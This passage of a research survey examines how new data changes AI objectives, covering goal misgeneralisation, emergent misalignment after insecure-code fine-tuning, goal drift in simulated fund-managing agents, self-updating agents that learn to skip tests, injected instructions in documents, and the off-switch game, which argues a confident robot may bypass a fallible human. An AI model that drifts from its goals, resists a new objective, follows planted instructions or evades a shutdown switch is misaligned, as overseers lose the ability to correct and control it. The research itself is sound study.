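R is the largest possible reward. The term ε_k is the smallest worst-case error that one pair of networks can achieve across *k* environments, and Δ is the further error from imperfect training. Adding environments can't lower ε_k, because the same networks have to fit more cases. But it may lower Δ by supplying more data, so the formula doesn't prove that performance gets worse with every added environment.

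Their fix gives the model a second input, a list of numbers that describes the environment's dynamics. To produce it, the agent explores at random for one episode before the task starts, and another network processes the record of its movements, which contains no rewards. The forward network uses this description together with *z*. In a further version, the researchers also train the model with *z* values close to the description, which keeps policies for different environments distinct.

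They tested the agents under conditions that did not occur in training. Four-Rooms and PointMass are mazes with changing layouts, AntWind is a four-legged robot walking in wind from changing directions, and Scene is a simulation with lower friction than before. Higher scores are better, and the scale for AntWind is different from the others:

| | Four-Rooms | PointMass | AntWind | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
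| Plain forward-backward model | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| Model with a label for each training environment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Model with inferred dynamics | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Inferred dynamics and separated policies | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

Bobrin and colleagues report up to twice the return of earlier methods. The gain over the plain model alone is larger in the mazes, at about four times in Four-Rooms and over five times in PointMass. In both mazes, the plain model did no better than an agent that moved at random. Labels worked very well in the training environments, with scores of 0.90 in Four-Rooms and 0.92 in PointMass, but were useless in new ones.

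The repair worked poorly when the record of exploration was shorter than an episode, and random exploration may reveal too little in a more complicated environment. The tests cover few kinds of change, and the reward function still has to lie in the span.

Even so, the experiment clearly separates functional adaptability from the ability to accept a new objective. The plain model could accept a new reward function but could not learn about a new maze. The researchers had to repair it before it could use data from its own past actions to adapt to the maze, which is functional adaptability in the standards' sense. A person still gives the repaired model its objective through *z*.

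### When a reward changes and nobody tells the agent

An agent with a full model of its surroundings can predict the next state and reward for any action, so after learning that one reward has changed, it should be able to work out a new policy for everywhere else. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test of this ability called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

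The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2, so an agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere. The experimenters then lower the reward at T1 to 1 and start the agent only in a small zone around it, from which it cannot escape. The agent can learn the new reward there but cannot visit the rest of the environment. When the experimenters let it start elsewhere again, an ideal agent heads for T2 immediately, because it has already learned the way there and T2 now gives the higher reward.

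The score, or regret, counts further training steps, weighted by the share of test runs in which the agent fails to reach T2 in time. An ideal agent scores 0. The researchers tested MuZero, a program known for its results on Atari video games, on a task in which an underpowered cart must climb a hill. At its best setting, MuZero scored 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, an older method that learns values without a model. MuZero still needed new experience to reach a conclusion it could in principle have worked out without it.

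A smaller experiment by van Seijen and colleagues suggests one reason. They compared agents in a grid whose models predicted one, two or five steps ahead:

| Steps ahead | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after learning the old task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Looking further ahead helped an agent learn from scratch but made it much worse at adapting. What happens one step after an action depends only on the surroundings, but the agent's position five steps later also depends on what it does in between. The five-step model had learned its predictions while the agent was behaving in a way that suited the old reward. The expected visits for the chest and the cupboard have the same fault, because they also depend on the agent's old behavior.

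### Old experience and forgotten experience

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They classified an agent as adaptive only if it could reach nearly the best possible return while still confined to the zone around T1 during training. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from images, on a task with a two-jointed arm and two targets, and neither adapted.

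Both agents keep a *replay buffer*, a large store of past experience from which they draw examples to train their models. After the change, the buffer still contains many records in which T1 pays 4. If a share *q* of its records for T1 are old, training pulls the predicted reward towards

4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q

Ignoring the distance to each target, the agent should prefer T2 once the predicted reward for T1 falls below 2, which requires fewer than a third of the records to be old. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in which DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of the second phase. The formula gives 2.5 when half the records are old.

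Emptying the buffer when the objective changes doesn't help. Wan and colleagues tried this and refilled the buffer with 50 episodes of random movement. DreamerV2 then learned the correct reward for T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong because it was now training almost entirely on experience from one small zone. The agent needed to identify both when the objective changed and which of its stored experiences were still accurate.

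They found two further causes in simpler agents. One is a model tied to the old policy, as in the five-step example. The other is planning that updates only the value of the agent's current position, so what the agent learns about T1 never changes the values of positions it isn't visiting. In their grid test, two agents with these faults did worse than Sarsa after the change. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

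Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues addressed the problem of old records with a buffer that forgets locally. When a new record arrives and the buffer already has enough records from nearby states, it deletes the oldest of those. The old rewards for T1 therefore disappear quickly, and the records of T2 stay. At the start, they train a separate network on random wandering to determine which states are near each other.

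With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q came close to the best possible return. On the hill task, the buffer held only about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. The method assumes that random wandering covers most of the environment and that distances between states never change. The arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, so the result may not carry over to tasks that need much longer plans.

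Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the agent's model into parts. The agent groups states by the rewards it finds early on and keeps a separate model and buffer for each group. When it receives a surprising reward, it identifies the group, deletes that group's old records and retrains only that model. They report that this also makes deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer adaptive. They also propose harder versions of LoCA with noisy rewards. In one of them, a zone around T1 becomes slippery when the reward changes.

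Grouping experience by reward suits a test in which one existing reward falls from 4 to 1. If people instead wanted the arm to avoid sudden movements, the important differences would be within the old groups, and the agent might have to regroup its experience.

Forward-backward models avoid the problem of old rewards because their training data contains no rewards. But somebody has to write down the new reward function, or at least label some states with the new rewards. The LoCA agents have to find the new reward by experience. This is harder, but closer to a case in which the people responsible change how they score a system and nobody tells its engineers.

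### Separate goals in self-adaptive software

Software engineers also had to choose where to put the goals of an adaptation loop. In *DYNAMICO*, Villegas, Tamura and colleagues (2012) observed that most systems of the time were designed with fixed goals and monitoring. They proposed a design with three feedback loops, one to manage the goals, one to adapt the software, and one to manage what the system monitors.

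Their example is an online shop that runs on a cloud provider's computers. Under the contract, the ordering service should spend at least 90% of its total response time processing an order rather than waiting. If an order takes 2 seconds, of which 0.3 seconds is waiting, the score is 85% and the system reconfigures itself, which is ordinary adaptation to a fixed goal.

The customer then renegotiates the contract and adds a goal for throughput, the number of orders the shop can handle in a given time. The required level depends on whether a special offer is spreading on a social network and whether it is Black Friday or the Christmas season. The old monitors measure only processing time. In DYNAMICO, the loop for goals passes the new target to the adaptation loop and sends new requirements to the monitoring loop. That loop then installs two sensors while the shop is running, one to count "likes"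 on the offer and one to track the date.

This handles a step that is easy to miss when someone changes only the number in a planner. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) adds that the lower loops must keep an explicit mapping to the requirements they serve. Engineers could then see which sensors belong to a goal and switch them off when the customer drops that goal.

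The design still leaves the choice of goals to people. The monitoring loop can detect that the service gets slower around certain dates and alert the operators that the contract needs a review, but it does not rewrite the contract. People also have to express each goal as a quantity the software can measure. The shop example uses the same method of adaptation throughout, so it doesn't show how the system would handle a goal that needed a new one. DeltaIoT's designers, for instance, had to build a latency model before the goal management layer that Weyns and Iftikhar describe could install the new loop.

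In 2025, Mahdavi Hezavehi still listed DYNAMICO among the field's well-known reference models. A reference model is a plan for dividing up the work, so its value depends on the systems engineers build from it.

### Goals as instructions

Language models accept new objectives in a much more convenient form, as written instructions. A user can ask one to translate a contract and then, in the next message, to list its risks. The parameters stay the same because the instruction is part of the model's input. Like *z* in a forward-backward model, the instruction selects from abilities that the model acquired in training, and it may not work for a task that training did not prepare the model for.

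A goal that changes halfway through a task is harder to handle than a new task. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find the cheapest flight from London to Rome for under £200, then says she would rather go by train after it has compared thirty flights. The agent's working text still contains the first request and notes on all thirty flights. Some of this is out of date, but some, such as her travel dates, still applies. The £200 limit may no longer apply, since she may have set it with budget airlines in mind. This is a version of the replay buffer's problem, and the agent may need to ask her about the limit.

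An evaluator could use LoCA's method by giving one copy of the agent the original request and then the change, and giving another copy a single request that already includes the change. If the first copy did worse, the difference would measure how much the old goal interfered. The evaluator should vary how late the change comes, because an agent that adapts after two steps may not adapt after two hundred. It would also help to include changes that leave most of the request alone, since an agent could adopt the new preference for trains but forget the travel dates.

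Instructions are convenient, but they usually reach the model as text alongside the documents and web pages it is working on. DYNAMICO keeps the contract and the sensor readings in different loops, but a language model has to infer from the text itself which parts are instructions from its user, and it can mistake an instruction hidden in a web page for one of them.

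## When new data changes what a trained system pursues

New data can change what a system pursues even when its specified objective stays the same. For example, a language model that follows an instruction hidden in a web page has taken on a goal from text it should have treated only as information. A similar mix-up can happen in a neural network's parameters, because they hold both what the system knows and what it tends to do with that knowledge. A successor representation keeps the two in separate tables.

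A toy model shows how new data can change what a system pursues by changing its parameters. Suppose an AI assistant's chance of giving a careless answer depends on three numbers: *c* for questions about code, *h* for questions about health, and *s* for both.

chance of careless code = σ(c + s)

chance of careless health advice = σ(h + s)

Here σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), which turns any number into a probability. The engineers train the assistant on careless code, which they believe to be good, until half of its code is careless. Later they train it on good health advice until its health advice is back to normal. Each example moves *s* by the same amount as the topic's own number, because both count equally in the sum:

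| | c | h | s | Careless code | Careless health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | −4 | −4 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| After training on careless code | −2 | −4 | 2 | 50% | 12% |
| After training on good health advice | −2 | −5 | 1 | 27% | 2% |

Training on careless code makes the health advice worse, although the training data contains no health advice. The later training repairs the health advice but leaves 27% of the code careless, which a test of health advice alone would not detect. The loss function is the same throughout. Real networks have billions of parameters whose roles are less clear, but they also share parameters between topics.

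### The coin at the end of the level

Sometimes a network learns the wrong goal during ordinary training, and nobody notices until conditions change. In the new setting, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

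In one experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a platform game. It started on the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gave a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles competently, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

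The agent scored badly on a correct reward function. In other cases, the specified objective can be at fault, such as when engineers score a news app on clicks.

The agent may not have made a mistake. Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in its experience favoured one over the other. In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour is as sensible a guess as shape, and the choice is wrong only because the designers intended the agent to look for lines.

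Two of the failures are harder to excuse. In a game with keys and chests, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, the researchers placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large, even though the cheese was often somewhere else by then.

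The new settings in these tests revealed which objective the agent had learned but did not change it. More varied training data did change it. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more variety helped further. Data could correct the learned objective here because the existing reward function already scored the new levels correctly.

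Random variety can be an inefficient fix. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand and the agent always misses it there, its average reward is 9.99 instead of 10, so training for a high average does little to correct the mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets, which is the full 10 on the level where it misses the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that only approximately maximises average reward, but not training that minimises the largest expected regret. In its grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than random variety, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

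Better adaptation does not by itself correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings and a separate, biased model of reward. If the agent gets better at predicting its surroundings, it may only pursue the wrong goal more competently. An evaluator who measured only those predictions would record the change as progress.

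### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the researchers found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48.

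Another model was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so insecure code alone did not explain the effect.

Fine-tuning of this kind uses an ordinary loss function, which measures how well the model predicts the answers in its training data, and the model had adapted well by that measure.

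The effect also occurs with data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced misalignment, although a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer.

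Others have found emergent misalignment in small models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that 27% to 35% of their answers to prompts outside those fields were misaligned.

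### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One popular explanation is that the model learns what sort of person would give such answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In their account, a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each further example is then evidence about what that assistant is like.

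A calculation shows why this could have broad effects. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer leaves a security flaw in half of all programs, and an honest one in 1% of them. By Bayes' theorem, one flawed program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the user has asked for a flawed program, both kinds of programmer would write one, so the probability stays at 1%. This would explain the harmless result with the security course.

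Taken literally, the calculation implies that malice should be almost certain after 6,000 flawed programs, yet most of GPT-4o's answers were still normal. Real training also doesn't apply Bayes' theorem to a list of distinct characters.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the networks. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available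 models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave one model the same answers to read under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing that difference throughout a later fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

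The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit, so the result doesn't show that engineers can train that habit without it spreading to other behavior. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast in his fine-tuning runs on code. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the version for a security course did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. All his results come from a single model with 14 billion parameters.

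Other researchers think the spread comes from the training process itself. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, say the question is open because supporters of each explanation have tested their ideas on different models and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, which fits Nadaf's view.

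### Remedies that can hide the problem

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on good health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5%.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show why such figures need care. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned two OpenAI models on the mixture. They then asked the usual test questions in two ways, once normally and once with a request to format the answer as a piece of Python code:

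| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The models had learned to misbehave in contexts that resembled the harmful part of their training. In the toy model, training on good health advice left a similar problem in the code. Further training on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations did not remove the effect either, so a clean score after 120 examples may not show that the effect is gone.

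In another test, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and the fish recipes contained poison. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

A different remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes what the training examples seem to imply. During training, engineers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this greatly reduces broad misalignment, although the models still write insecure code. So a model can learn the narrow habit without changing as broadly, at least on standard tests.

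Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the network into a state close to the one the training instruction produced. Training models on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning is still useful because it reduces the rate of misbehaviour in these contexts, though it does not eliminate it.

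### How much of the effect is real

For most of these rates, another language model graded the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regraded one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless data. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music produced 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on toilet humour produced 4.5%. This suggests that some of the reported effect may come from any unusual training, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training without giving it a new character.

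That is a good reason to doubt small effects, but a less convincing explanation for rates of around 30%. However, figures from different models and question sets are not strictly comparable.

Domingues and colleagues built a more careful test, with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out questions from the field of the training data and, for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, trained a second model on the same requests with good answers. They calculated the change in each behaviour as

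shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 20% of answers before training and 60% after, the shift is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, or 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Across eight open models, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on good answers barely shifted, so the harmful answers caused most of the difference. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, which may account for some of its large shift.

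The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected. This is encouraging, but the Qwen result may have a technical cause. The fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to each other, in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. The other 48 use a different mechanism that the training did not change. The researchers also ran each combination of model and data only once.

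### Agents that drift during a task

An agent can depart from its goal even if its parameters never change, because its earlier actions and everything it has read during a task remain in its text input. When this happens gradually and nobody has changed the objective, it is called *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Technical Report* by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available shares served one goal or the other.

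The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but no instruction to switch. The researchers compared its purchases with those of an agent under no pressure. If the unpressured agent put 80% of its money into the right shares and the pressured one put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2. When the goal was stated simply, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling an agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

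Stronger wording was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. In a second test, the agent was instructed to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, though it was slightly slow to sell the old ones in the hardest cases.

The researchers suspected that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. To test this, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated word of the same total length. Most agents drifted much less, so the length of the text alone doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. But most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were not statistically significant,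 and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

They also advised against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for the best one. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps of pressure. But when some of these models took over a fund from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted, they continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across the fund tests. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

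Menon and colleagues also tested how well agents accept a new objective. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions to call for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although both had resisted pressure well in the first test. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons in writing before it acts mostly switched. An agent that keeps its goal under pressure can therefore be bad at taking on a new one. The test was somewhat unfair because nobody told the agent about the change and its own record still showed 15 steps of pursuing profit, which might reasonably confuse it.

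Some of the measured drift may also be a matter of judgement, because drift scores measure departure from the written goal whether or not that goal is a good one. In a simulated emergency department, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, then pressured them to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in would get a worse drift score, but many people would think better of it. Arike and colleagues had similarly noticed that their emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or avoiding harm.

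### Agents that update themselves

An ordinary agent's text input usually lasts only for one task, but some agents keep notes for later tasks or write their own tools. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases in which such self-improvement leads to undesirable or harmful results. They report that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security weaknesses into tools they made and reused. This happened even with agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

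Suppose a company's coding agent saves a note on every repair that a manager approves within an hour. Repairs without thorough tests are quicker to read, so managers approve them sooner and they make up most of the agent's notes. When the agent consults those notes, it learns to skip thorough tests, although it is still instructed to write reliable software. This is functional adaptability as the standards define it, because the agent is using the results of its past actions. A drift test that starts each run with an empty memory would not detect this change.

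The company could delete the notes, which is easier than retraining a network. But if the agent had already used them to write a tool that skips tests, deleting the notes would not change the tool.

### Instructions inside the data

A user who asks a model to summarise a letter wants it to read the letter but ignore any instructions inside it. People do this easily because they know who wrote the letter and who asked for the summary. Developers can help a model by marking where the letter begins and training it to respect the mark, but the model still processes all the text with the same parameters. If it obeys an instruction in the letter, its behaviour serves someone else's objective even though the user's has not changed.

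An evaluator could measure how well a model keeps the two apart by using a harmless question, such as "What is the capital of France?" The model should answer the question when it is part of the user's request and ignore it when it appears in the letter. The score would be the share of letters in which the model ignored the question, counting only questions it answers when a user asks them. Without that condition, a model too weak to answer anything would get a perfect score. The evaluator should also check the quality of the summaries, since a model could avoid following any hidden instructions by ignoring the whole letter.

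Menon and colleagues ran a related test in which the developer told the model to pursue profit and the user told it to lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. The test measures which of two instructions a model prioritizes, so a model could do well on it and still mistake data for an instruction. The results also predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B followed the developer more often than any model except the two GPT models, yet it readily continued another agent's drift.

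A change of task can also show up inside the network. *Get my drift?* (2024) records a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it reads, once after the model has read only the user's task and again after it has also read the data. The researchers subtract one set from the other and train a simple classifier on the differences, using examples in which the data did or did not contain an extra task. The classifier can then identify inputs where the data has introduced a new task. It worked well even without a prompt that the researchers had added to make the model's current task easier to read from its activations.

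The method can raise an alarm before the model acts. However, it detects only that the task has shifted, not whether whoever caused the shift had the right to do so. If a user forwarded her own note and asked the model to follow it, the activations might shift in much the same way, so the system would need a separate record of where each piece of text came from. Detectors of this general kind can also respond to the wrong cue. Gupta and colleagues found that some deception detectors raised false alarms on honest text, and a detector for new tasks might similarly react to any sentence phrased as a command.

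### Objective, habit or persona

Calling something a system's "objective" suggests that the system adjusts its actions to reach the same result in different circumstances. Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a test that estimates the probability that an agent was heading for some goal rather than following a fixed rule with no goal. In a simple grid, the probability was above 99.9% for an agent that still walked to the goal's old position after the researchers had moved the goal. It was about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from a new position. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

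Even in CoinRun, the agent's objective is hard to identify exactly. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how good each situation is. The critic gave the highest value to standing next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got that far. The two parts had learned different goals, and the actor's goal of moving right is close to a habit.

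Goal drift seems to include both changed objectives and habits. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of the hardest test, GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in a large majority of runs, so it makes sense to say its objective had changed. In the follow-up, several newer models named the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares they already had. That failure is better described as a habit, and clearer instructions about existing holdings helped some models.

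For emergent misalignment, "persona" fits better than either word. The fine-tuned models behave badly in many unrelated ways, and only some of the time, rather than working steadily towards one result. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same overall misalignment rate on a standard test, and in 68% of the pairs, at least one type of behaviour differed by more than 0.20. A single changed objective would not obviously produce such varied results. Anthropic has also identified "persona vectors", patterns of network activity that control character traits.

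The word "persona" can make a loose collection of tendencies sound like a person. Dubiński and colleagues write of "conditional personas", since a mention of fishing can be enough to change how a model behaves, which is rarely true of a person. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute goals to the assistant as a character, as readers do with characters in a novel, but they are unsure whether the character accounts for everything the system does. If the underlying network had goals of its own, a developer could improve the persona without changing those goals.

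## Systems designed to learn their objective

Some researchers want data to change what a system pursues, as the insecure code unintentionally did with GPT-4o. They design systems that treat people's behaviour as evidence of what the system should do for them. These systems are the hardest theoretical case for the distinction between adapting to data and accepting a new objective, because they receive a person's new wish as more data.

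The best-known design is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed. A human and a robot act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

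A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but not start wanting coffee itself. Its objective is to maximise her reward, whatever that turns out to be. New data changes its estimate of θ and therefore its behaviour, but not its specified objective. A thermostat of this kind would estimate S as well as k, perhaps from how often the residents put on jumpers.

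Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. Suppose also that the robot starts with every θ equally likely and assumes she is doing what is best for her at the time. If she makes two paperclips, it estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

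A person's choice of two paperclips would be evidence of different wishes if the person were trying to teach the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the robot's update depends on the human's entire policy as well as the action it has just seen. The designers therefore have to supply a model of how wishes lead to actions before the robot can learn from any data about wishes.

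### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses this design to examine when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case it is, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

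This works only because her choice gives the robot information about the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 the robot could expect from acting at once.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer, and a small rate of human error can then outweigh it:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 5% of the time |
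|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain whether an action is good gains nothing by waiting for a human who never errs, because she would only confirm its choice. If she sometimes errs and the action is probably good, then with these payoffs waiting is better only if her error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should therefore bypass a human who errs 5% of the time.

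Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot benefits from waiting when it is unsure and her decisions depend strongly on the action's value.

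A robot should sometimes bypass the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. A robot can also be certain of someone's preferences and still have reason to wait, because she may know a fact about the situation that it lacks. Designers can't simply keep the robot uncertain, though. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

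A wrong model of the human is more troubling. Suppose the robot with the 60% estimate assumes that its owner errs 5% of the time. It announces a plan to rearrange the kitchen cupboards, hears no objection and goes ahead. By Bayes' theorem, her silence raises its estimate that she approves to about 97%. The remaining 3% is less than her assumed error rate, so the robot has no reason to ask next time. If she was asleep, her silence was not evidence of approval, and the robot has stopped asking the question that might have revealed its mistake.

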